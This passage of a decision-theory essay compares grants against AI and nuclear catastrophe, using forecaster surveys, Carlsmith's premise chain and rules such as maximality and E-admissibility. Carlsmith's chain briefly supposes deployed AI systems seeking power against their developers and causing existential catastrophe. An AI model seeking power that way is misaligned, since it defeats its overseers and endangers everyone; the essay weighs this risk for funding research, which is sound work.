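|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 90–99% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 80–95% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 10–60% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 20–80% |
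| This ends in existential catastrophe | 37% | 5–50% |
| All five | 5% | 0.07–23% |

Recent evidence about AI mostly bears on the first premise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that it happens this century. But raising the first premise's probability from 65% to 99% multiplies the total by only about 1.5. Nearly all of the range's width comes from the last three premises, which faster progress does not settle. Good experiments on whether developers can control their systems would narrow the range more than evidence of faster progress would.

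The nuclear range is far wider than the AI range as a ratio, even though nuclear war has the better historical record. But the AI range is wider in percentage points, at 23 against 2. Width in percentage points matters more when the donor calculates expected lives, since a risk that might be 0.00005% or 0.005% is small either way.

Carlsmith's chain covers only systems that seek power against their developers' intentions. It omits people who use AI to kill on a large scale, so the total probability of an AI catastrophe should be higher. Long chains also tend to produce low answers. A forecaster who cautiously gives 80% to each of ten steps ends up with 11%, and may have forgotten that each step assumes the earlier ones have already happened, which often makes that step more likely.

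### What the forecasters said

The largest set of matching forecasts for both dangers comes from the 2022 tournament. From June to October, its 169 participants forecast alone and in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion had not materially moved either the experts or the superforecasters towards the other group's views.

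The table adds two older sources that the institute compiled: a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Source | Event | AI | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% |
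| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. A donor who used the catastrophe estimates to rank existential risks would therefore reverse the superforecasters' own ranking. The expert estimates have a different weakness, because AI experts judged AI and nuclear experts judged nuclear war, and people who choose to study a danger may be unusually worried about it.

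The AI figures in the last four rows range from 0.38% to 10%, but in three of the four sources the AI figure is about five times the nuclear war figure. In Ord's estimates, it is 100 times the nuclear war figure.

The tournament's AI forecasts date from 2022 and probably understate the risk that the same people would estimate today. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants had also said how their forecasts would change if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered would have raised the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert from 2% to 6%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with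 known answers, and people's accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-term risk, so track records don't show which group to trust.

Newer forecasts of AI risk give separate probabilities for different speeds of progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

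In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to an existential catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so the answers are not directly comparable with forecasts for 2100.

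The 2024 survey is the most thorough on nuclear war. Its 110 experts and 41 superforecasters typically spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the experts' median estimate of 5% by 2045 would become about 17% over the 74 years to 2100, and the superforecasters' 1% about 3.5%. But the survey's threshold was 10 million deaths, compared with about 800 million in the tournament, and the survey took place before New START expired.

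Forecasts that look similar can cover different events. In December 2025, the crowd on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave a 29% chance that a nuclear device would be detonated somewhere before 2027 (*Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated*). The question included tests, so a donor who used 29% in the first row of the nuclear chain would greatly overstate the risk of war.

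### Why two separate ranges are not enough

The donor now has materials for two ranges, but a representor consists of complete probability functions. Each member of the committee therefore needs a credence in every combination of events, including a nuclear war that AI sets off. Such a war could start if an AI system misread radar data, or if a nuclear power attacked a rival that was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. Hadshar notes that forecasters in the tournament named nuclear weapons as one means by which AI could cause a catastrophe.

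Suppose one member's credences in an existential catastrophe this century are 1.5% from AI without a nuclear war, 0.3% from a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, and 0.2% from a nuclear war that AI sets off. An AI specialist with these beliefs would report 1.7% for AI, and a nuclear specialist would report 0.5% for nuclear war. The reports add up to 2.2%, but the total risk is 2.0%, because both specialists counted the 0.2% from a nuclear war that AI sets off.

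The shared 0.2% still counts toward the value of both grants, since either safer AI or a better hotline might prevent that war. If the donor funds both, adding the two benefits would count the prevention of that war twice.

Published forecasts rarely separate the risk of nuclear war cleanly from the risk from AI. In the 2026 panel, for the scenario with rapid AI progress, the median expert put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The 5-point difference may not capture all the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else. Some panellists argued that AI was becoming entangled with every route to catastrophe, so their AI figure may already include most of the nuclear wars they expect. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial and separate. The same 10% for AI could therefore fit quite different probabilities of nuclear war.

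The risks also share causes. Suppose each committee member has a credence w that AI progress will be rapid, ignoring anything between rapid and slow. Using the panel's medians, the member's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10% × w + 2% × (1 − w). Suppose also, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 6% if progress is rapid, because of military competition, and 4% if it is slow. A member with w = 0.2 then has 3.6% for AI and 4.4% for nuclear war, while a member with w = 0.8 has 8.4% and 5.6%. If the donor keeps only the two ranges, 3.6% to 8.4% for AI and 4.4% to 5.6% for nuclear war, AI seems to be anything from 0.64 to 1.9 times as dangerous. The highest ratio pairs 8.4% for AI with 4.4% for nuclear war, a combination no member holds. The members' own ratios run only from 0.8 to 1.5.

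The same problem affects the chains. Multiplying the lowest figures at every step gives the bottom of the range only if one reasonable person could hold all of them at once. Someone who thinks safe AI systems are very hard to build may also expect developers to notice and deploy fewer of them. Leaving out combinations that nobody could sensibly hold narrows the range, and it only requires considering the steps together.

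Joint probability functions also determine how the donor learns from evidence. If an AI system caused a serious false alarm at a missile-warning centre, the donor would update each function in the set, and the credences in both catastrophes would change. Two separate ranges don't specify how much one should change when the other does.

### Mistakes that make a range too wide or too narrow

The previous section showed that a committee learns almost nothing, which philosophers call inertia, if its members' opinions can count for any number of observations, s. After 81 years without a nuclear exchange, the top of the range for the yearly probability of one is 2.4% with s = 2, 55% with s = 100, and 99% with s = 10,000. If the committee admits every value of s, the range stays at 0 to 100%, and it would stay there even after 81 million such years.

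Extreme members are easy to exclude at the top of the range, because nobody really believes that a nuclear exchange next year is 99% likely and that the peace since 1945 was a fluke. The bottom is harder, because a member with a tiny t and a large s resembles a real person who has great confidence in deterrence and would need a lot of evidence to change their mind. The less worried participants in the 2024 survey stressed how long deterrence had worked. The formula can't determine whether such confidence is reasonable, so the donor has to decide.

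Pooling forecasts has the opposite problem, because it can make the range too narrow. On the 38 resolved tournament questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, so a donor who wants one number has good reason to use it. But a range between two medians, such as 0.38% to 3% for extinction from AI, leaves out half of each group and can produce a ranking that the evidence doesn't support. Pooling can also create a view that nobody holds. In the Carnegie workshops, the typical participant's answers implied that if all-out war happened, there was a 70–75% chance it would come about by one particular path, but participants favoured at least five different paths for every crisis. Averaging their answers would turn several confident opinions, most of which must be wrong, into what looks like cautious uncertainty.

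Agreement can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the question that researchers answered in 2023. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from 241 independent pieces of evidence, and a donor who took 3.5% to 15.8% as the range would be too confident.

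Treating the spread among experts as one's own imprecision is also a mistake, because some of the spread comes from slips, rounding and different readings of the question. The Carnegie researchers think there is probably no meaningful difference between some of their smallest estimates, such as one in 10 billion and one in a quadrillion. A donor who admitted every workshop participant to the committee would have a range covering 20 orders of magnitude, mostly because people are bad at expressing "practically impossible" as a number. The spread also depends on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member's answer fell between 40% and 60%, but the people who chose to attend were hardly a neutral sample.

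The donor can weigh expert forecasts like any other evidence when setting the range, and a probability stays in unless the donor can find good grounds to rule it out. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both seem to belong, since months of argument between the two groups gave neither a decisive reason to abandon its view. Fodor's published estimate of 0.0005% for extinction from AI by 2120 is harder to include, because the donor would have to be almost certain that at least one premise in the argument for AI catastrophe is false, and be able to say which one.

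## Turning risk estimates into options that can be compared

The donor now has a committee of probability functions, each with a credence in an AI catastrophe and a credence in a nuclear one. A grant only pays for work that lowers one of these risks a little, so for each function the donor also needs an estimate of how much the grant lowers the risk and how valuable that reduction is.

### What one grant is worth

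Let r be the probability of the catastrophe if the donor keeps the money, r′ the probability if the donor makes the grant, and V the value that the catastrophe would destroy. The grant is worth (r − r′) × V. It helps to split the drop in probability into the size of the danger and the share of it that the grant removes, s = (r − r′)/r. Then

value of a grant = r × s × V

A grant that backfires has a negative s. Ruhl's (2023) guide for philanthropists, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, also treats uncertainty about probabilities, consequences and risk reduction as separate problems.

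Because the three numbers multiply, the bigger danger may not be the better target for a grant, as in the donor's first example. In the discussion of the online essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, its author puts the near-term risk of extinction from AI at 59.8 million times the risk from nuclear war, but guesses that the best AI grants are much less than that many times as cost-effective as the best nuclear grants. One reason is that a nuclear war that left survivors could make other catastrophes more likely, so work against nuclear war also has indirect effects.

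Some well-known figures leave out s. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an existential catastrophe from AI, even if the risk is only about 1%. This figure is for removing the risk entirely (s = 1). It is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but the donor can't use it to decide whether a particular AI grant is better than a particular nuclear one.

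### Four probability functions

Suppose each grant removes one thousandth of the risk it targets. This is generous for a single grant but keeps the numbers readable. As before, the loss is 8 billion lives. The committee has three members, P1, P2 and P3, and a fourth, P4, may join. All the figures are illustrative.

| Function | AI risk | Nuclear risk | AI grant (expected lives) | Nuclear grant (expected lives) | AI minus nuclear |
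|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40,000 | 16,000 | +24,000 |
| P2 | 2% | 1% | 160,000 | 80,000 | +80,000 |
| P3 | 20% | 1% | 1,600,000 | 80,000 | +1,520,000 |
| P4 | 0.5% | 1% | 40,000 | 80,000 | −40,000 |

Across P1 to P3, the AI grant is worth between 40,000 and 1,600,000 lives and the nuclear grant between 16,000 and 80,000. The AI grant ranks first because it is worth at least twice as much as the nuclear grant on every function. The two ranges overlap between 40,000 and 80,000, but, as with the earlier committee of two, that does not prevent a ranking. The overlap appears only when the donor compares P1's value for the AI grant with P2's value for the nuclear grant, and nobody on the committee holds both views.

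Adding P4 removes the ranking, because P4 values the nuclear grant at twice the AI grant. The ranges stay the same, since P4's 0.5% and 1% were already in the table. Two committees can therefore have the same two ranges even though only one of them can rank the grants.

So the donor has to decide whether P4 is a reasonable view. It combines a sceptic's figure for AI with a pessimist's figure for nuclear war, which is unusual because forecasters' estimates for the two dangers tend to rise together. But it isn't absurd, since someone could think both that developers will keep AI systems under control and that a nuclear winter would be very hard to survive.

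### Comparing differences instead of ranges

Ranking options by their separate ranges is a common mistake. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses the term interval dominance for ranking one option above another only if its whole range lies above the other's. His example uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails.

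If p is the chance of heads, the first bet has an expected value of 4p, which runs from 1.12 to 2.80. The second has an expected value of 4.4p − 0.3, which runs from about 0.93 to 2.78. The ranges overlap almost completely, so interval dominance does not rule out either bet. But subtracting one value from the other gives

4p − (4.4p − 0.3) = 0.3 − 0.4p

which is 0.19 when p is 28% and 0.02 when p is 70%. The first bet is better for every chance the coin might have.

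The remedy is to subtract one option's expected value from the other's under each probability function before looking at the spread. The last column of the table does this for the grants, and the donor only needs to check whether all of its signs agree. Troffaes points out that interval dominance is still useful when there are many options, because it needs fewer calculations and never eliminates an option that comparing every pair would keep. For n options, interval dominance needs 2n calculations and comparing every pair needs n² − n. With two grants, interval dominance needs four calculations and the pairwise comparison needs two, so the correct method is also quicker here.

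### Factors that cancel

So far every function has used the same V, but the committee may disagree wildly about it. One member may count only people alive today, while another counts trillions who might live later. The difference between the grants on any function is

V × (AI risk × AI share − nuclear risk × nuclear share)

so V stretches or shrinks the difference but cannot change its sign, provided that V is positive and the same for both catastrophes. Suppose P1 puts V at 8 trillion lives and the others keep 8 billion. P1 now values the AI grant at 40 million lives and the nuclear grant at 16 million. The ranges are far wider than before, and the AI grant still ranks first with P1 to P3. (If some member thought humanity's survival would be bad on balance, V would be negative and that member's ranking would flip, a doubt that belongs with long-run effects.)

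*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct published comparison of AI and nuclear spending. It compares AI safety research with research on "resilient" foods, such as mushrooms, that people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the value of the long-term future very hard to quantify, so they express every loss as a percentage of it, which avoids having to estimate the total.

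Other uncertainties cancel in the same way. Suppose both grants help only if governments act on advice from outsiders, and the donor's credence that they will ranges from 5% to 50%. Each grant's value is then uncertain by a factor of ten, but the ranking doesn't change, because each probability function in the donor's set applies the same figure to both grants. The donor should therefore check which reasons for being unsure apply equally to both options.

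A factor such as V cancels out of the comparison only if it multiplies every term. Suppose every member also sees a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers, and suppose the nuclear grant removes a thousandth of that risk too. This adds 0.05 × 0.001 × 1 billion, or 50,000 lives, to the nuclear grant and nothing to the AI grant. On P1, with V at 8 billion, the nuclear grant is now worth 66,000 lives and the AI grant 40,000, so the AI grant no longer ranks higher. It ranks higher again if V is more than about 17 billion lives, because its advantage on P1 grows with V and the extra 50,000 does not. The donor therefore has to know whether V is above that threshold.

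### Changing the share of risk removed

Nobody has shown that the two grants remove equal shares. If the recoverable war is again left out and the nuclear grant removes k times the share that the AI grant removes, the AI grant is better on any function whose AI risk is more than k times its nuclear risk. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 2.5 on P1, 2 on P2, 20 on P3 and 0.5 on P4.

| Nuclear grant's share ÷ AI grant's share | Committee of P1 to P3 | Committee of P1 to P4 |
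|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | AI grant first | AI grant first |
| From 0.5 to just under 2 | AI grant first | No ranking |
| From 2 to 20 | No ranking | No ranking |
| Above 20 | Nuclear grant first | Nuclear grant first |

With P1 to P3, the AI grant no longer ranks first if it still removes one thousandth of AI risk but the nuclear grant removes two thousandths of nuclear risk. The two grants then tie on P2 at 160,000 lives, so the AI grant is not better on every function. If the nuclear grant removes more than twenty thousandths, it ranks first, even though AI is the bigger danger on all three functions.

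A donor will usually be unsure of both shares. Suppose each could be up to f times higher or lower than one thousandth, in any combination. In the worst case for the AI grant, the nuclear share is f² times the AI share, so the AI grant still ranks first only if f² is below 2. The donor would therefore have to know each share to within a factor of about 1.4.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong value within a single probability function. P3's credence of 20% in an AI catastrophe might be an average over two possibilities to which P3 assigns equal probability. If AI systems are fairly easy to control, the risk is 5% and the grant removes two thousandths of it. If they are very hard to control, the risk is 35% and the grant achieves nothing. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed, one thousandth, and by 8 billion people gives the 1,600,000 lives in the table. But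 the grant helps only in the case where the risk is lower, so its expected value under P3 is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 8 billion, or 400,000 lives, a quarter of the figure in the table.

### What the evidence says about the shares

No experiment can measure how much a grant lowers the chance of human extinction. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists methods for estimating this effect, and marks randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate results, which a donor can observe, but someone still has to guess how those results affect the final risk.

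Denkenberger and colleagues built their estimate from explicit guesses. For AI, they supposed that about 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total amount of work would avert a further 3% of the bad outcomes (range 0.1% to 10%), or 0.006% per added researcher. They multiplied this by 1.4 because early additions do more good than late ones, and by 2.3 because a new researcher tends to bring in others. On these assumptions, each extra researcher would remove about 0.02% of the AI risk and cost about $6 million over a whole career, so $100 million would remove roughly 0.3%.

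For nuclear war, they drew on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. On average, respondents estimated that spending $100 million on resilient foods would remove 30% of the long-term damage from a full-scale war. Sandberg, who chose the inputs for a second version of the model, put the reduction at 20%. Resilient foods would lower the chance that a war ruins the long-term future, not the chance of war itself, but both enter the formula in the same way.

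The food work came out ahead in both versions, with a 98% or 99% probability that the next dollar does more good there than in AI safety. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the probabilities were 84% and 93%. Much of the advantage comes from assuming diminishing returns, with the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to the total already spent. The food work had received less than $1 million, while the AI field was expected to receive $3 billion. On the same assumption, if AI safety spending reaches $30 billion, the next AI dollar will do a tenth as much good as in the model.

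The inputs are weak. Only 8 of the 32 researchers surveyed replied, and four of the eight had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops resilient foods and ran the survey. Two of them had co-written the paper. Respondents estimated what percentage of the damage the work would mitigate, which presumes that it would help. The work could also do harm, because leaders who expect their people to be fed may fear war less. Denkenberger and colleagues deducted 4% for this in one version and 0.4% in the other, partly by asking how far fear of nuclear winter had reduced the Cold War arsenals. They adapted the AI half from an unpublished model and didn't test how sensitive its results were to the inputs. They also treated the two dangers as independent, though they admitted that a nuclear war could stop anyone from building advanced AI.

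A figure like 98% also comes from spreading one probability distribution over all the inputs, as someone with a precise credence would. A donor with a representor needs to know whether any reasonable function reverses the result. Denkenberger and colleagues looked for such reversals at the point where the food work had its biggest lead. In the survey version, they had to move three inputs to their pessimistic ends, after which AI safety came out about 4.5 times better. One of the three was a 0.0048% yearly chance of full-scale war. The lowest figures in the donor's own nuclear chain, a 10% chance of an exchange by 2100 and a 5% chance that it escalates, give about 0.007% a year, which is not much higher. Whether the committee should include a member with all three pessimistic views depends on whether one reasonable person could hold them together. With Sandberg's inputs, the result reversed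 only after five changes.

Economists have also studied how much to spend on AI risk without knowing what share of it the spending would remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life, much like the formula for a grant. In the main calculation, Jones assumes that half of a 1% risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the best policy is to spend nothing. With no measurement of effectiveness, Jones ran 10 million simulations that covered nearly every possible value. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

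The two models can be compared by the share of AI risk that the first $100 million would remove. With American GDP at about $29 trillion, Jones's main assumptions imply a share of about one millionth. The inputs that Denkenberger and colleagues chose imply about three thousandths, more than two thousand times as much. Much of the gap comes from untested assumptions about how returns change as spending grows. Jones's curve describes spending in the trillions and makes the first dollars only slightly more effective than later ones, while the other model makes early work far more valuable than later work.

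People who have to publish a ranking anyway rely on judgment. Impact List, a website that ranks donors by the expected value of their gifts, rates AI risk as the most cost-effective cause on its default assumptions, according to *Introducing Impact List*. In a discussion of the site, its creator says the resilient-food alliance should ideally have its own analysis. A commenter replies that the alliance comes out ahead of AI safety in the peer-reviewed estimates but closer to equal in outside analyses, so giving both the same figure is reasonable.

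Suppose the donor is much better informed than any of these sources and can place each grant's share between 0.3 and 3 thousandths. The nuclear share could then be anything from a tenth of the AI share to ten times as large. At ten times, the nuclear grant is worth 48,000 lives and the AI grant 12,000 on P1's risks, and 240,000 and 48,000 on P2's. The AI grant stays ahead only on P3's risks, by 480,000 lives to 240,000. P1 to P3 therefore no longer support a single ranking, and learning for certain that P2 had both risks exactly right would not restore the earlier one.

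## Applying maximality and E-admissibility

When no grant is best according to every probability function in the representor, the donor needs a rule for which grants are permissible. Maximality and E-admissibility are the best-known rules that don't require a ranking. They always permit the same options when there are only two, but can differ when there are three or more.

### Two definitions

Let R be the representor, and let E_p(X) be the expected value of option X on a probability function p.

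- X is maximal if, for every other option Y, some p in R gives E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y).
- X is E-admissible if some p in R gives E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y) for every other option Y.

Maximality and E-admissibility differ only in that maximality lets p change from one rival to the next. An option is maximal if, for each rival, at least one committee member doesn't think the rival is better. It is E-admissible if at least one member ranks it first, alone or in a tie.

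Levi named E-admissibility, and Troffaes also traces the idea to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Walley introduced maximality for sets of probabilities. Some authors call it Walley–Sen maximality because the economist Amartya Sen studied choice from incomplete rankings in general, where a maximal option is likewise one that no other option beats.

Every E-admissible option is maximal, because a probability function on which it does at least as well as all its rivals is also one on which it does at least as well as each of them. With two options there is only one rival, so the rules are equivalent, which is why the donor could compare the AI and nuclear grants on four probability functions without first choosing a rule. But De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, shows that the rules differ whenever the set of probability functions contains more than one.

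### Three grants

Suppose the donor also considers a grant for preventing pandemics. The main uncertainty is whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will come soon. Let q be the probability that it will, and suppose the donor's probability functions give q every value from 0.1 to 0.9. The AI grant does the most good if transformative AI comes soon, because other people will then have little time to do the same work. The nuclear grant does the most good if it doesn't, because a new hotline will then have decades to prevent a war. Using invented figures, the expected number of lives saved, in thousands, is 10q for the AI grant, 10(1 − q) for the nuclear grant, and 4 for the pandemic grant.

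| Grant | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Nuclear | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Pandemic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To apply maximality, the donor compares the grants in pairs by subtracting one value from the other:

- AI minus nuclear is 20q − 10, which runs from −8 to 8.
- AI minus pandemic is 10q − 4, which runs from −3 to 5.
- Nuclear minus pandemic is 6 − 10q, which runs from 5 to −3.

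Each difference is linear in q, so the donor only has to check the two ends of the range. Every difference changes sign between them, so no grant dominates another and all three are maximal.

To apply E-admissibility, the donor checks whether there is a single q at which a grant does at least as well as both others. The AI grant does so when q is 0.5 or more, and the nuclear grant when q is 0.5 or less. The pandemic grant would need 4 ≥ 10q and 4 ≥ 10(1 − q), so q would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. This is impossible, so the pandemic grant is not E-admissible. If it were worth 6, it would do at least as well as both others at any q from 0.4 to 0.6.

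| Value of the pandemic grant | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | AI, nuclear | AI, nuclear |
| From 1 to just under 5 | All three | AI, nuclear |
| From 5 to 9 | All three | All three |
| Above 9 | Pandemic | Pandemic |

(A rule that judges each option by its worst case always gives a ranking or a tie, and with the pandemic grant at 4 it would put that grant first, because the other two can each fall to 1.)

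The rules disagree because the donor knows that, whatever q is, either the AI grant or the nuclear grant beats the pandemic grant by at least 1, but can't say which. This is enough to reject the pandemic grant under E-admissibility, while maximality permits it unless a single alternative is better on every function. De Bock's mathematics starts from judgments like the donor's, that a set contains at least one desirable option, without requiring anyone to identify it.

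### Checking larger menus

With more than two scenarios, the donor can't read the answer off a line. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, works through an investor's choice of shares in three possible states of the economy. These are the payoffs of four of the shares, relabelled with letters:

| Share | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 |
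| B | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 |

The investor's evidence puts 40% of the probability on scenario 1 and 10% on scenario 3. Another 20% belongs to scenarios 1 and 2 in unknown proportions, and the remaining 30% could be distributed in any way among all the scenarios.

To see whether B dominates C, subtract C's payoffs from B's, which gives 45, −26 and 1. Then put the uncertain probability wherever it hurts B most:

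0.4 × 45 + 0.2 × (−26) + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−26) = 5.1

B is ahead of C even in the worst case, so it dominates C. B also dominates D, with a lead of at least 0.4. B can trail A by as much as 1.2, and A can trail B by as much as 25.2, so neither dominates the other. A and B are therefore the maximal shares.

To test whether a share is E-admissible, the investor looks for probabilities that fit the evidence and make the share worth at least as much as every rival. A computer can do this by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Denœux's version minimizes the total amount by which the share falls short of its rivals, and the share is E-admissible if that minimum is zero. Share A is E-admissible because, at probabilities of 60%, 0% and 40%, it is worth 31.4 and its closest rival, B, is worth 30.2.

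The search takes more computing than the pairwise comparisons, so Denœux suggests finding the maximal options first and searching only among those. If only two options are maximal, the search isn't necessary. Each is at least as good as the other on some probability function, and every other option is worse than one of the two on that function, so both must be E-admissible. Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree only when three or more options are maximal.

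A donor might also have no explicit probabilities to start from. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) start with choices a person has already made, find all the probability functions that agree with them, and apply E-admissibility to a new menu of options. In their example, the earlier choices imply that one of two new options is better than doing nothing, but not which one, so doing nothing is not E-admissible.

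### Splitting the money

Suppose the pandemic grant is worth 4, and the donor gives half the money to AI work and half to nuclear work. If half a grant does half as much good, the split is worth

5q + 5(1 − q) = 5

on every q. The split therefore dominates the pandemic grant. Maximality permitted the pandemic grant only because the split wasn't on the menu. The split doesn't have to be exactly even, either. If the AI share is a, the split is worth 9 − 8a when q is 0.1 and 1 + 8a when q is 0.9, and both figures are above 4 if a is between 3/8 and 5/8.

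The result depends on how much good a partial grant does. If half a grant did 60% of the good, because the first dollars achieve the most, the even split would be worth 6 on every q. If half a grant did only 30% of the good, perhaps because it couldn't pay for a full-time researcher, the split would be worth 3 and would no longer dominate the pandemic grant. The donor could then toss a fair coin and give everything to AI on heads and to nuclear work on tails, which has an expected value of 5 on every q regardless of how much good half a grant does.

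One of the six bets in Troffaes's coin example, a fixed payment of 2.35, is maximal but not E-admissible. Suppose you instead choose at random between two of the other bets, with a 20% chance of one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and an 80% chance of one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Your average payoff is then 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than 2.35.

These examples follow from a general result. When the menu includes all mixtures, the maximal options and the E-admissible options are the same. The economist David Pearce proved a version of this for games in 1984, and Troffaes states it for sets of probabilities. The easy half of the proof shows that every E-admissible option is maximal. If an option is best on some probability function, no mixture can do better on that function, because a mixture's value is an average of values that are no higher.

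The other half can be proved with a game about an option N that is not best on any function. The donor picks a mixture of the other options, an opponent picks a probability function from R, and the donor's score is the mixture's lead over N on that function. If the opponent moves first, the donor can always get a positive score, since on each function some option beats N. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the donor can do just as well by moving first. So a single mixture must have a positive lead over N on every function, and so dominates N. For the pandemic grant, the opponent's best choice is q = 0.5, where the best alternative leads by 1, and the even split leads by 1 on every function.

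The theorem requires R to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the committee had just two members, with q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and the pandemic grant were worth 6. Neither member would rank it first, because each thinks another grant is worth 9. But no split between AI and nuclear work would dominate it, because the two members' values for any split add up to 10 and so can't both be above 6. The rules would still disagree. Adding a member with q = 0.5 would end the disagreement, since that member would rank the pandemic grant first.

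Levi's original definition used convex sets, but Decadt and colleagues allow sets with gaps because past choices can imply a set with separate pieces. Convexity seems a mild assumption for a single probability such as q, since a donor who finds both 0.1 and 0.9 reasonable would struggle to explain why 0.5 is not.

Splitting money between permissible grants is not always permissible. If the pandemic grant is worth 6 and R covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, the donor may choose any of the three grants under either rule, but may not split the money evenly between AI and nuclear work. That split is worth 5 for every q, so the pandemic grant dominates it. Uneven splits between the two are also dominated, because the donor would do more good by moving an equal amount from each to pandemic work.

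### Reasons for preferring maximality

Mogensen concedes that maximality can permit an act that isn't best on any function in the representor, and considers this the rule's most important fault. A committee using maximality could give the pandemic grant 4 when every member would rather have given the money to something else. Mogensen still thinks maximality may be the better rule on balance, but doesn't insist that it is correct.

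One attraction of maximality is that the donor prefers one grant to another only when every committee member does. Any other rule that ranks options in pairs by their expected values will sometimes make the donor prefer one grant to another when a member disagrees. E-admissibility avoids this by not ranking pairs.

Mogensen's first objection to E-admissibility uses an urn of 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, so Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility excludes the combination while maximality permits it. If it is reasonable to dislike unknown odds, this counts in favour of maximality.

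The argument is weaker than it looks. Each of the two choices has only two options, so maximality and E-admissibility agree about each one, and both permit either bet. The rules could disagree only if the person made both choices at once, by picking one of the four combinations of bets.

| Package | No blue marbles | 30 blue marbles | 60 blue marbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, and "blue or yellow" | $100 | $100 | $100 |
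| Red, and "red or yellow" | $133 | $100 | $67 |
| Blue, and "blue or yellow" | $67 | $100 | $133 |
| Blue, and "red or yellow" | $100 | $100 | $100 |

*Expected payoff of each package.*

The cautious person's package, red and "blue or yellow", is E-admissible after all, because all four packages tie if a third of the marbles are blue. If the person has to pay even $1 extra for known odds, the package is worth $99 and is no longer E-admissible. It is no longer maximal either, because the package in the last row is worth $100 on every probability function in the representor. The rules disagree about the cautious package only if the representor includes probabilities of blue above and below one third but not one third itself.

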